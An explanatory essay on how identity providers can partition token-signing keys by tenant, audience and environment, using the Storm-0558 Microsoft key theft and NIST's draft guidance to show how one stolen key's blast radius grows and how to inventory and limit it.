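# Partitioning token-signing keys by tenant, audience and environment

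## How signed tokens work and what a signing key can forge

An identity provider is a service that authenticates people or software and issues tokens, which are signed, time-limited records of who someone is or what they may do. Companies run or rent one so that employees can log in once and open email, payroll and the code repository without a separate password for each. Each application that accepts the tokens is a relying party. The identity provider signs its tokens with a cryptographic key, the token-signing key, and anyone who obtains a copy of that key can make tokens whose signatures relying parties will accept as genuine.

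*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two login architectures. In a stateful system, the application asks a central server about the user's session, and the server can end that session when something looks wrong. In a stateless system, the token carries everything the relying party needs, so the relying party doesn't contact a central server. Stateless systems cope better with very large numbers of requests and can work across organisations, but an issued token is hard to revoke. The relying party also has little evidence beyond the signature, which makes the signing key worth stealing.

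### One login, step by step

Suppose Ana works for a firm called Birchwood and wants to see her payslip. Her browser requests the page from the payroll application. The application has no session for her, so it redirects the browser to Birchwood's identity provider with a request that contains the application's identifier and a nonce, a random value used only for this login. The identity provider authenticates Ana, perhaps with a password and a security key. It then creates a token recording the login, signs it, and sends it to the payroll application. The application checks the token and opens a session without ever receiving her password.

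The token can reach the payroll application by two routes. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, NIST's final rules for federated login (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), calls them the front channel and the back channel. On the front channel, the token passes through Ana's browser. On the back channel, the browser carries only a short-lived, single-use reference, which the payroll application exchanges for the token over a direct connection to the identity provider. NIST prefers the back channel because it gives outsiders fewer chances to capture a token or insert one of their own.

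Software also logs in. For example, a nightly backup job may obtain an access token, which grants access to one particular service, and send it with each call to a storage system. Ana's token is an identity token, which describes a user and her login. A third type, the refresh token, lets its holder get new tokens when the old ones expire.

### Inside a token

Most newer systems write their tokens in the format that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, standardised. A signed JSON Web Token has a header, a payload and a signature, with a full stop between one part and the next. The parts look like gibberish, but only because the format encodes them in a web-safe alphabet, and anyone can reverse the encoding without a key. Decoded, Ana's token might look like this (all the values are invented):

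```
Header
{
  "alg": "RS256",
  "typ": "JWT",
  "kid": "key-2026-10"
}

Payload
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/birchwood",
  "sub": "u-58213",
  "aud": "payroll",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "nonce": "n-7Qx2Lw",
  "groups": ["staff"]
}

Signature
kR3vT0c9...
```

The header gives the signing algorithm and the key's identifier, "kid". In the payload, "iss" names the issuer, the authority with which relying parties associate a set of public keys. The subject, "sub", identifies Ana by a value that need only be unique within that issuer. The audience, "aud", is the relying party for which the identity provider made the token. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970. The provider issued the token at 09:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, and it expires at 10:00. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally recommend a lifetime of at most an hour.

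The JSON Web Token standard by Jones and colleagues makes all the payload fields optional. Protocols built on the format are stricter. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), the specification for a common login protocol, requires issuer, subject, audience and expiry in every identity token. Issuers may also add their own fields, like "groups" above. The worked example in the JSON Web Token standard has a field that marks the subject as "root", the account with unlimited rights on a machine.

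The signer can write any text in the header and payload. The signature is computed from that text and the private key, so changing even one character of the text makes the old signature invalid. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the key signed exactly this text. It does not prove that Ana exists, that she logged in this morning, or that she belongs to the group "staff". An honest identity provider fills in those fields from a real login, but only its software enforces this, not the mathematics of the signature.

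A forger still faces a few practical limits. The token's issuer and key identifier must lead the relying party to the public key that matches the stolen private key. The subject must be one the relying party recognises, so the forger must first learn a user's identifier, though Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that unencrypted tokens can leak usernames and email addresses that help with this. If the relying party sent a nonce, the token must contain it, but this is a small obstacle on the front channel, where an attacker who starts the login from his own browser can read the nonce in the request.

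SAML, an older login standard that many companies still run, uses an XML document called an assertion. The assertion contains the issuer, subject, audience restriction and validity period, and an XML signature covers them. SAML relying parties are called service providers, and identity providers publish their public keys in a metadata file.

### Public keys and how a relying party finds them

A token-signing key is the private half of a key pair. The identity provider uses it to sign tokens and has to keep it secret. The public key can only check signatures, so the provider can give it to every relying party, or publish it, without enabling anyone to sign.

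Some systems use a single symmetric key to both sign and verify tokens, so the relying party can forge tokens addressed to itself. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against using symmetric keys to sign tokens, partly because they are harder to rotate and protect. They note, however, that proper practice requires a different symmetric key for each pair of issuer and relying party, so the loss of one key exposes only that pair.

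With key pairs, the usual arrangement is a published key set, a list of the issuer's current public keys at a web address. The common format is the JSON Web Key Set, or JWKS. For the issuer in Ana's token it might read as follows, with the long numbers cut short:

```
{
  "keys": [
    { "kid": "key-2026-10", "kty": "RSA", "use": "sig",
      "alg": "RS256", "n": "yQ3fV8...", "e": "AQAB" },
    { "kid": "key-2026-09", "kty": "RSA", "use": "sig",
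      "alg": "RS256", "n": "t7Lm2d...", "e": "AQAB" }
  ]
}
```

An administrator tells the payroll application once which issuer to trust. *Validating an OpenID Connect ID Token*, a guide from the identity software vendor Curity, explains how the application uses the issuer's address to find the key set. When Ana's token arrives, the application reads "key-2026-10" in the header, finds the key set entry with that identifier, and uses its public key to check the signature. Before letting her in, it must also make other checks, such as the issuer, audience and expiry.

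Key sets commonly hold more than one key because identity providers periodically replace their keys. The provider publishes the new key before retiring the old one, and relying parties accept both for a while so that logins don't fail during the change. The provider withdraws trust from a key by removing it from the set.

A token's header identifies the key used to verify it, and a forger controls the header. If a relying party accepts any key in the published set, a thief who holds one of the private keys can put the matching identifier in the header. Without a further check, dividing signing authority between two keys in the same set gives a thief two keys to steal, and either one gives the same access.

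### A stolen token and a stolen key

Ana's token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. According to Temoshok and colleagues, an attacker who gets either a captured or a manufactured token past the relying party can impersonate the user there. The two kinds differ in how often the attacker can do this and which users the attacker can impersonate.

| | Stolen token | Stolen token-signing key |
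|---|---|---|
| Identity | The one user whom the token names | Any user |
| Reach | The audience in the token, usually one relying party | Every relying party that accepts the key |
| Duration | Until the expiry time | Until relying parties stop accepting the key |
| Login at the identity provider | A real one took place | None |

The stolen-token column needs some qualification. A token may name several audiences, although the NIST guidelines forbid that at their two higher levels of assurance. A relying party that tracks token identifiers will refuse a token it has already seen. An identity token's expiry time limits when it can start a session, but the session may outlast it, so a thief who presents Ana's token at 09:59 can still be reading payslips at noon. A stolen refresh token can be used to get new access tokens for much longer.

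An attacker who has the signing key needs none of Ana's credentials and no contact with the identity provider. He can put her identifier, or the chief financial officer's, in a token and sign it. He can also choose any expiry. A careful relying party will reject a token valid for ten years, but he can sign a new short-lived one every hour. Passwords and second factors don't stop him, because the identity provider checks those before it signs and he skips that step. The provider's login records contain nothing about him.

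Attackers forged tokens in the SolarWinds compromise, which came to light in December 2020. They first got into victims' networks through a tampered software update, then took over administrator accounts that controlled Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft identity provider that organisations run on their own servers. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, this exposed the signing certificates, and the intruders minted SAML assertions that let them bypass multifactor authentication and read high-value email.

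Some designs make a forged token harder to use. A relying party that accepts tokens only over the back channel fetches each one from the real identity provider, so a token forged elsewhere cannot reach it. Relying parties can also require a second proof from something the signer does not control, such as a hardware key that the user has registered directly with the relying party. NIST reserves this measure for unusual risk because it inconveniences users. Much software still sends access tokens directly to the service it wants to use, and that service relies mostly on the signature to detect forgeries.

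### Why the audience field does not stop a forger

The audience field can restrict a token to one application, but it does not by itself limit the damage from a stolen signing key, because whoever holds the key can put any audience in the tokens they forge.

The audience field confines a genuine token to the service it was issued for. Suppose a dishonest operator of the payroll application copies Ana's token and sends it to Birchwood's email service to read her mail. The audience field lists "payroll" and not the email service, so the email service must reject the token under the rule that Jones and colleagues set. The operator cannot change "payroll" to "email" because the signature would no longer match the text, and he lacks the private key needed to make a new one.

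A forger who has the private key can write "email" as the token's audience before signing it. The email service compares that audience with its own name, finds a match, and passes the token as correctly addressed. Audience checks can't catch this forgery because the key holder chooses the value being checked. In their list of threats, Galluzzo and Regenscheid include audience checks as a remedy for tokens used in the wrong place, but not for a compromised signing key.

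However, a relying party can refuse the key. If the email service does not accept the key that signs payroll tokens, it will reject any token forged with that key, whatever the forger writes in the fields.

### Tenants, environments and partitions

Large identity services give each customer, such as Birchwood, a tenant, which is a separate space within the shared service with its own users and settings. An environment is a group of systems that an operator runs apart from others, such as production, staging (a copy on which engineers try out changes), or a government cloud run separately from a commercial one.

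A partition is a set of tenants, applications or environments that has its own signing key, which no relying party outside the set accepts. Generating a separate key is easy, but ensuring that every relying party outside the set rejects it is harder. The Storm-0558 intruders could open government mailboxes with a stolen consumer key because relying parties outside the key's intended set accepted it. A key's blast radius is everything a thief could reach by using it to forge tokens that relying parties accept.

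I compare three designs using a hypothetical service with 200 tenants, each using the same 10 applications. That makes 2,000 combinations of a tenant and an application. I assume nothing about how valuable each combination is.

If all 2,000 tenants share one signing key, an attacker who steals it can forge tokens for any of them. A shared key is attractive because it is simple for the provider, which has only one key to guard and one key set to publish.

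With a key per tenant, a thief who steals Birchwood's key can forge tokens for Birchwood's 10 applications but not for the other 199 customers. A key per environment is a coarser partition. A thief with the production key can still forge tokens for every tenant and application in production, but the staging key, which more engineers can probably access, is useless there. Galluzzo and Regenscheid similarly argue for separating commercial from government keys because providers do not protect all keys equally well.

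If each application has its own key, someone who steals the payroll key can forge payroll tokens for all 200 tenants, but not email tokens. The stolen key exposes 200 tenant-application pairs, compared with 10 for a tenant key, but Birchwood loses less because only its payroll is exposed. An operator can also give each tenant a separate key for each application, so that a stolen key exposes only one pair, but this requires 2,000 keys.

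The NIST draft, which was open for public comment until the end of January 2026, favours partitioning signing keys. It tells providers to scope them "at the lowest reasonable level", such as a single tenant, a customer or a set of customers, but does not explain how to judge which level is reasonable.

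## Finding out what each key can open

Dividing signing authority starts with a list of every token-signing key and, for each key, every relying party that would accept a token signed with it. The identity provider can usually list its own keys quickly. Finding out which keys each relying party accepts takes longer, because that information is in the relying party's settings, software libraries and saved files, and often nobody has collected it.

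### Defining the blast radius

For a signing key k, the blast radius B(k) is a set of triples, each made up of a relying party r, a subject s and a permission p:

```
B(k) = { (r, s, p) : some token signed with k makes relying
                     party r grant permission p to subject s }
```

The triple (payroll, Ana, read payslips) belongs to B(k) if someone holding k could sign a token that makes the payroll application show them Ana's payslips. Here, "subject" means an issuer and an identifier together.

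Since a thief controls every field, the triple counts if the relying party would accept any version of the token. The set therefore depends on which public keys each relying party loads and what it checks afterwards, not on how the identity provider intends to use the key. Its engineers may have a strict rule that a certain key signs only for consumer accounts, and its software may always have followed that rule, but a thief with the key can sign tokens without that software.

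A key's blast radius can therefore grow even if the key doesn't change. If the email team switches to a longer list of trusted keys and adds no further check, every key on the new list can open the mailboxes, and the people who guard those keys may never find out.

The permission in the triple needs as much care as the relying party. If an application reads a user's rights from the token, for instance from the "groups" field, a forger can give himself any right by writing it there. An application that looks up rights in its own records limits him to what real accounts can do, though he can choose the administrator's account. Some permissions also lead to others, because a forger can get genuine credentials from a relying party that issues its own tokens or access keys. The list has to include whatever those credentials can open.

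I(k) is the set of triples that the identity provider meant the key to open. Any triple in B(k) but not in I(k) is hidden acceptance. Listing only the relying parties can miss it, because an application may rightly accept a key for some of its users and wrongly accept it for others.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

In June 2023 Microsoft discovered that a signing key was unexpectedly being accepted for government email. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private-sector members set up in 2022 to examine major cyber incidents. Microsoft called the intruders Storm-0558 and has called them Antique Typhoon since August 2024. Several sources assess that the group has ties to the Chinese government.

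Microsoft ran two identity systems. The older one, which it designed more than 20 years ago, served people with personal Microsoft accounts, such as Hotmail users. The other, then called Azure Active Directory and now Entra, served companies and governments. Each had its own signing keys, managed separately, and a key from one system was not supposed to work in the other.

The consumer key in this case dated from 2016. Microsoft replaced its enterprise keys automatically, but it still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed this because it had difficulty hardening the consumer key systems. No automated alert warned the responsible teams about old keys. By 2023 Microsoft no longer signed tokens with the 2016 key, but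 relying parties still accepted tokens signed with it.

The separation between the two systems failed at the relying parties. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company introduced a common endpoint in September 2018, a single web address that listed the public keys of both systems for applications that served both personal and business users. These applications had to check for themselves which system a key belonged to. Microsoft updated its documentation to explain this, but the libraries it supplied for verifying signatures did not make the check.

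In 2022 Microsoft's mail system moved to the common endpoint. Its developers assumed that the libraries did all the validation, so they added no checks of their own. The mail system would then accept a token signed by a consumer key in a request for a business mailbox. The 2016 key had not changed, but according to the Cyber Safety Review Board it could now open essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations.

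The intruders were reading mail by 15 May 2023. According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), they used a forged token to enter Outlook Web Access, the browser version of the mail service, and called an interface there that issued tokens for Exchange Online. A design flaw in this interface also let them get a new token by presenting one that it had issued earlier. Microsoft had to withdraw the key and also clear stored data in other systems to cancel the credentials that the intruders had derived from their forgeries.

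The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a premium log of mailbox access, and its analysts had written an alert, called Big Yellow Taxi, for unusual entries. The department saw anomalies on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first suspected that malware was stealing genuine tokens from users' devices, and did not establish until 26 June that a consumer key had signed the tokens. No Microsoft system signed business tokens with a consumer key, so investigators could attribute every such token in the logs to the intruders.

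Microsoft counted 22 affected organisations (its first public figure, in July 2023, was about 25) and 503 related personal accounts. The intruders got into the mailboxes of the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They could have opened far more mailboxes. Microsoft believes they limited their targets to lower the chance of detection, so the number of victims is a poor measure of the blast radius.

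The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys or had set up an alert for old ones. It also concluded that if consumer keys had not worked for business accounts, the intrusion would have been far narrower and would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer.

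The second counterfactual follows directly from how the attack worked, and it is the best evidence in the case for separating keys. But the personal accounts, some of which belonged to the same officials, would still have been exposed, because the consumer key opened those by design. Separate keys would also have blocked only this method of entry. After Microsoft invalidated the key, the intruders almost immediately began phishing to regain access to the mailboxes.

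### Which other applications the key could have opened

Microsoft's early statements named only its own mail services. The security company Wiz looked further in *Compromised Microsoft Key* (July 2023), and its method is a good model for an inventory. The researchers began with the lists of public keys Microsoft published for different types of application. They compared current and archived copies and found that one key, present since at least 2016, had disappeared from a list between 27 June and 5 July 2023. Its fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had given for the stolen key. Its certificate had expired in April 2021, but applications still trusted it.

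They then worked out which types of application relied on a list that contained the key:

| Accounts the application was meant to admit | Whom a forger could impersonate |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Any personal-account user |
| Personal accounts and accounts from any organisation | Any personal-account user, and organisational users too if the application did not compare the token's issuer with the key's |
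| Accounts from any organisation, but no personal accounts | Nobody, unless the application wrongly used the common list |
| Accounts from one organisation | Nobody |

The finding covered applications on version 2.0 of Microsoft's login protocol. Those on version 1.0 did not use the key. The version 2.0 applications included Microsoft products such as SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive, and other companies' applications with a "Login with Microsoft" button. The second row shows why the definition of a blast radius should include subjects. Those applications were right to accept the key for a personal account, but some would also have accepted it for an employee of a company that had never used consumer login.

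A Microsoft spokesperson told The Record that many of the claims were "speculative and not evidence-based" (*Microsoft disputes report that Chinese hackers could have accessed suite of programs*), and the company later added that it had not observed such outcomes "in the wild". Wiz replied that Microsoft's security response team had reviewed the post for technical accuracy.

The objection concerns what the intruders did, whereas Wiz analysed what they could have done with the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board largely agreed with Wiz's analysis, writing in 2024 that the intruders could have used the key against other Microsoft and third-party applications, some of which trusted it intentionally and others because their code failed to validate tokens properly. Wiz's remark that "millions of applications" were potentially vulnerable is less well supported, since its post gives no basis for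 the number.

It is harder to establish whether the intruders used the key elsewhere. Microsoft told the Board it was confident they had not, based on log analysis and its tracking of the group. But the Board also heard that Microsoft's logs normally went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started before 15 May 2023. In its September 2023 *Storm-0558 Update*, Wiz asked whether Microsoft had logs old and detailed enough to rule out forgeries against other services. Most application owners could not check for themselves because few recorded which key had signed a token.

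### How the intruders got the key

How Storm-0558 obtained the key is not publicly known. In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation. In that account, a consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, and the crash dump, a snapshot of its memory, accidentally included the key. Staff moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where the intruders reached it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft said at the time that it had no logs showing the theft.

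On 12 March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account and said that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It had told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November 2023. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let key material leave the secure signing environment, but the Board found no evidence that the key had been moved inappropriately. Microsoft had by then drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. Whether the intruders also took other keys remained unresolved.

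No later public account appears to have established how the key was stolen. Microsoft's July 2023 analysis, last modified in June 2025, still describes the method of theft as a matter of ongoing investigation. Without a date for the theft, nobody can say how long the intruders held the key before May 2023. An inventory should record what each key opens even when its storage looks safe, because Microsoft had kept this key in an environment it described as highly isolated.

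### A worked inventory of five keys

The hypothetical service from earlier has 200 tenants, 10 applications and five signing keys. In this example, it also has staging copies of the 10 applications, each with one test tenant, and a separate archive where former employees look up old payslips with personal accounts. The table counts pairs because they are easier to tally than full triples.

| Key | Meant to open | Hidden acceptance | Pairs meant | Pairs found |
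|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | All 10 production applications, all tenants | The 10 staging applications | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| Personal | The payslip archive | Email, all tenants | 1 | 201 |
| Service (signs for software such as the backup job) | Storage, all tenants | Payroll, all tenants | 200 | 400 |
| Staging | The 10 staging applications | Reporting in production, all tenants | 10 | 210 |
| Retired in 2024 | Nothing | Contracts, all tenants | 0 | 200 |

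Judged by the third-to-last column alone, the service has a serious problem in four places and a trivial one in the first row, but the counts don't show what each key permits or how easily someone could steal it. If the reporting application only lets people read, the staging key opens 200 sets of reports but cannot change them, and a full inventory would record that permission. The business key may be in a hardware security module, a device built so that keys cannot be copied out, while a dozen engineers can read the staging key from a configuration file. In that case, the staging key's 210 pairs may deserve attention before the business key's 2,010.

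Each row has a different cause, and a different question would have exposed it.

The personal key opens email because the email application fetches its public keys from a shared endpoint, as Microsoft's mail system did. Someone should find out where each relying party gets its keys and read the list at that address. This step needs no special access, and Wiz did it from public pages. If the list includes keys the application doesn't need, the next step is to check whether the application compares the key's owner with the issuer named in the token.

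Payroll accepts the service key because the business and service keys are in the same published key set, and payroll's old library accepts any key in the set, whatever its purpose. The question to ask developers is which library and version they use, and which checks it leaves to them. The answer may differ between systems in the same company. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft's systems verified tokens with a variety of libraries, which made the repair more complex. Good documentation doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since Microsoft's own mail developers misjudged what their library did. Wiz inferred that customers might have made the same mistake. Microsoft has since released libraries that make the check automatically, but an application benefits only once someone updates it.

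The retired key is easy to leave out of the inventory. The provider removed it from the published set in 2024, but the contracts application keeps its own copy of the public keys on disk and never refreshes it. The inventory should include every key the provider has ever used, and each relying party's owner should know whether it stores copies and how often it replaces them. Wiz warned that applications with a saved copy of the stolen Microsoft key would remain open to forgery after Microsoft had revoked it, and passed on Microsoft's advice to refresh such copies at least once a day. Applications may also accept a key after its certificate has expired, as happened with the 2016 key.

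Trust between test and production systems can cause trouble in both directions. Here, the production reporting application still trusts the staging issuer because an engineer copied its settings from staging at launch. Checking which production systems trust a test issuer finds such cases. The reverse check, for test systems that trust production keys, finds the extra ten pairs in the first row. These pairs can matter even though a thief with the business key already has access to production, because test systems often give every user administrator rights. If one of them holds copied customer data or the passwords for deploying software, the thief gains something he couldn't get from the production applications.

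Some relying parties belong to customers or other companies, and the provider cannot read their settings, but their owners can do part of the checking. Wiz published a command that lists the applications in a Microsoft customer's directory that accept personal accounts or accounts from other organisations. The list omits single-organisation applications, which the stolen key could not open. Organisations that write their own login software need their own inventory. Dhavase (2025), in *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, warns that such systems could allow attacks on a similar scale if their builders neglect security.

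Settings and interviews can be wrong, so the provider should also test each key by signing a token for a dummy account and presenting it to every relying party. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the private keys. When CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tried to recreate the Storm-0558 attack, it could imitate the theft of email but could not forge the token without the key.

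One accepted token proves that a triple belongs to the key's blast radius. A rejection proves only that this particular token failed, so testers should vary the issuer, tenant, audience and subject, as a thief would. Microsoft speculates that Storm-0558 discovered the flaw in the company's mail system by trial and error. If the provider has destroyed the private half of a retired key, it can no longer sign test tokens. The only way to find out what that key can open is then to search the relying parties for saved copies of the public key.

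## Separate keys for each tenant and each environment

Once an operator knows what each key gives access to, it must decide how widely each key should be valid. The natural boundaries are ones the operator already has, such as those between customers, between a commercial and a government cloud, or between staging and production.

### What must differ on the two sides of a boundary

A provider can give each partition its own key, published key set and issuer name. Separate keys alone don't isolate the partitions, because relying parties may accept any key in a shared set. If Birchwood and a second customer, Alder, have different keys but share a key set and an issuer name, a thief with Birchwood's key can still read Alder's payslips.

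The provider could publish the two keys at separate addresses. That is enough if Birchwood has its own copy of the payroll application, because an administrator can configure that copy to use only Birchwood's key set. But in this example, one payroll application serves all 200 tenants and must choose a key set for each token it receives. The standard way to choose is by the token's issuer field, so the two tenants also need different issuer names.

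When all three are different, the payroll application reads the issuer in the token, loads that issuer's key set and checks the signature. If the thief names Alder as the issuer, the application loads Alder's keys and the signature fails. If he names Birchwood, the signature passes, but he gets only Birchwood's payslips. This protection works only if the application identifies the customer from the issuer. Some tokens also have a separate tenant field. If the application trusts that field without comparing it with the issuer, the thief can name Birchwood as the issuer and Alder as the tenant, pass the signature check and get Alder's payslips.

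Changing issuer names late is awkward. A subject identifier need only be unique within its issuer, so a careful application identifies Ana's account by both issuer and subject identifier. If the provider moves Birchwood from a shared issuer to its own, the application treats Ana as a new user even though her subject identifier is the same, and someone has to link the old accounts to the new ones.

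A provider can avoid this by giving each tenant its own issuer name and key set address from the start, even while one key signs for every tenant. Applications that look up keys by issuer won't need changes when the provider later puts a different key behind each address. Until then, theft of the shared key still exposes every tenant, and customers may wrongly take the separate addresses as proof of separate keys.

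### Comparing the boundaries

The table uses the same service of 200 tenants and 10 applications, including its staging copies. For this comparison, 12 of the tenants are government bodies in their own cloud.

| Boundary | Tenant-application pairs that one stolen key opens | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| None: one key for everything | 2,010, including staging | One theft exposes every customer |
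| Groups of 10 tenants | 100 | Customers share a risk with strangers |
| Each tenant | 10 | Every shared application must handle 200 issuers |
| Government and commercial clouds | 120 with the government key, 1,880 with the commercial key | People who work in both clouds need two accounts or a trust link |
| Staging and production | 10 with the staging key, 2,000 with the production key | Customers get no protection from each other |

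A single key is the easiest to protect well, because the provider can put all its effort into one signing system. Each application also has only one key set to load. The argument for a single key is strongest in consumer services, where each customer is one person and a key for each would be impractical. After the Microsoft intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended tying keys to customer tenancies, but it wrote that limiting keys to individual customers suits only "some cases". A consumer service could still divide its users into 100 blocks, each with its own issuer, so that a stolen key exposes about one account in a hundred.

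With a separate key for each tenant, the provider also knows which customer to warn if a key is stolen, and can replace that key without interrupting other customers' logins.

Separate keys make shared applications harder to run. Payroll must load and refresh 200 key sets, and it needs a trustworthy way to find the key set of each new customer. An accountant who serves five customers needs either five identities or a token exchange service, which trades one issuer's token for another's. That service links the partitions again, so whoever controls it may be able to cross from one tenant to another without a second key.

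Tenants also vary in size and importance. With one key per tenant, a ministry with 100,000 employees and a bakery with six may each have a single key. If the ministry has departments that shouldn't be able to open each other's records, it may need several tenants.

Having groups of customers share keys reduces the number of keys, and the main choice is how to form the groups. Grouping customers alphabetically limits how many of them one stolen key exposes. Grouping them by sensitivity lets the provider spend more on guarding the most important keys, but it also puts the most attractive targets behind the same key. It may be better to give separate keys to the few customers that a capable attacker would single out and shared keys to the rest.

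A government cloud is a group defined by law and contract. Its boundary should cover the signing system and its staff as well as the key, because it is meant to protect one side better than the other. The table may understate the boundary's value, since the 120 government pairs could matter more than the 1,880 commercial ones. The boundary does little for the 188 commercial tenants, which still share a key.

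Separating keys by geographic region also complicates failover. If the signing system in Frankfurt fails, the one in Dublin can take over only if it holds Frankfurt's key, which puts that key in one more place, or if Frankfurt's applications accept Dublin's key, which lets anyone who steals it forge tokens for Frankfurt. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require protected channels for copying keys, and acknowledge that operators copy them to several systems for failover. An operator who wants strict regional separation may have to put a spare signing system inside each region.

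Separating keys by environment is the easiest division to make. It needs two or three keys, customers never see it, and it protects production from a key that engineers handle more casually. Testing becomes somewhat less realistic, because engineers can't test against real customers' logins and have to maintain test accounts. Microsoft describes one way to support this, using a set of tenants with strict access controls that it built for testing, development, demonstrations and work with partners.

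Operators can combine these boundaries without multiplying the key counts together. The example service needs 200 keys for its production tenants, one for staging and perhaps one for development, so 202 in total. The government cloud adds none, because its 12 tenants already have their own keys. Its separate signing system still keeps those keys from a thief who breaks into the commercial one.

### NIST's draft rules on key scope

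The December 2025 draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid has two central rules on scope. The first is that keys should be scoped "at the lowest reasonable level", and the second is that a key made for one segment must not be usable outside it. The first rule leaves room for argument, since a provider could claim that one key for all its federal customers is the lowest reasonable level.

The second rule is stricter because it depends on what relying parties accept. A provider that gave Birchwood and Alder different keys in one shared key set would break it, even if each key signed tokens only for its own customer.

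The draft applies both rules to federal systems. Keys must be specific to the tenants approved under FISMA, the US law on federal information security. For example, a key that signs for a provider's commercial tenants should not be valid in a tenant approved under FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for government use. Where organisations need to accept each other's logins across such a boundary, the draft proposes a trust agreement that records the limits on each key.

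The draft is written for federal agencies and their cloud providers, and despite the word "must," following it is voluntary unless a policy or contract makes it binding. Agencies also can't set most of these boundaries themselves. In the draft's example of how provider and customer divide responsibility for online software, only the provider signs tokens. An agency can ask about key scope before it buys and put the answer in the contract.

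NIST's page still listed the document as an initial public draft in early May 2026, so the December 2025 wording on scope appears to be current. That wording may change, because NIST asked reviewers specifically about operational problems and good practice in limiting keys.

### How large providers divide their keys

The Cyber Safety Review Board met the major US cloud companies to compare Microsoft's design with theirs. It found that the others had rebuilt their identity systems in different ways after Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign against Google and many other companies. Researchers have linked that campaign to the group behind the 2023 intrusion.

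Google moved to stateful tokens as far as it could. When it issues a credential, it records an identifier for it in a database, and it checks for that record when someone presents the credential. A token forged with a stolen key has no record, so Google's services can refuse it even though the signature is valid. This limits the damage to those services more than dividing the key would. But the Board noted that the method does not work for other companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. The scope of the key still matters for those services, and the Board did not describe how Google divides it.

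Amazon Web Services gives each customer separate authentication keys for each user or role, and the customer's software signs each request with keys derived from them. Oracle's cloud requires each customer tenancy to have its own key pair, which is also used to sign each request. Neither design authenticates these requests with bearer tokens, so neither relies on a shared token-signing key that a thief could steal from the provider.

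These examples support limiting each key to one customer, but they are an imperfect guide for an identity provider. The payroll application in the earlier examples belongs to another company and accepts tokens signed by Birchwood's identity provider. Replacing those tokens with requests signed by the user's own software would mean changing the application. The Board also relied on briefings from the companies and reported no tests of their systems.

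Even so, the Board recommended that cloud providers use separate keys for each customer. It argued that every practice it recommended to them was already in use at at least one major provider and would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. It also asked the bodies that maintain OpenID Connect and SAML to add requirements or security advice on key scope to those standards.

Public descriptions of other identity services are less complete. Keycloak is an open-source identity provider that divides its users into realms, which operators often use as tenants. In a message to Keycloak's developers, *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, Łaskawiec (2026) refers to the "Token (Realm) Signing Key", which implies that the key belongs to a realm. He also writes that automatic replacement of these keys seemed to be on the project's list of future work. The lack of it would be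 a drawback for anyone planning 200 realms.

| Service | Who shares a key | Source of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft personal accounts, at the time of the 2023 intrusion | All customers | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| Microsoft identity systems, including Entra ID, in late 2025 | Partitions exist for "many key types", with no boundaries named | Microsoft |
| Google | No scope given; Google checks many tokens against its own records | Cyber Safety Review Board |
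| Amazon Web Services, for requests to its own cloud | Nobody; each user or role has separate keys | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| Oracle's cloud, for requests to its own services | Nobody outside the customer's tenancy | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| Keycloak | Apparently the users of one realm | Łaskawiec |
| Okta, Auth0 and Amazon Cognito | Unconfirmed; the comparison below can help | None |

The Amazon row covers the company's request-signing design, which does not issue tokens, so it leaves out Cognito, Amazon's token-issuing login service for other people's applications.

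A customer can check any of these token services for shared keys by fetching the published key sets of two unrelated tenants, one of which can be a trial account, and comparing them. The customer needs to compare the key material itself (for an RSA key, the long number labelled "n") and not just the identifiers, because a provider could list one key under two names. If the same public key appears in both sets, a thief with the matching private key could sign tokens for both tenants.

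If the two tenants' key sets have no keys in common, the provider probably signs for them with different keys. A customer should repeat the comparison after the provider replaces its keys, because both sets will have changed. The comparison can't show which keys the provider's own applications accept. Microsoft kept its consumer and enterprise keys separate, but its mail system accepted both.

### Microsoft's finer partitions

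After the Board's review, Microsoft published a chart matching the Board's recommendations to actions in its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that began in November 2023. These actions include a commitment to "adopt more fine-grained partitioning of identity signing keys and platform keys". In its overview of the programme, Microsoft says this partitioning is meant to limit the impact if someone compromises one segment of its keys. The chart gives no measurable target for partitioning, although it does for several other commitments, such as stateful or equally durable checks for 100% of identity tokens.

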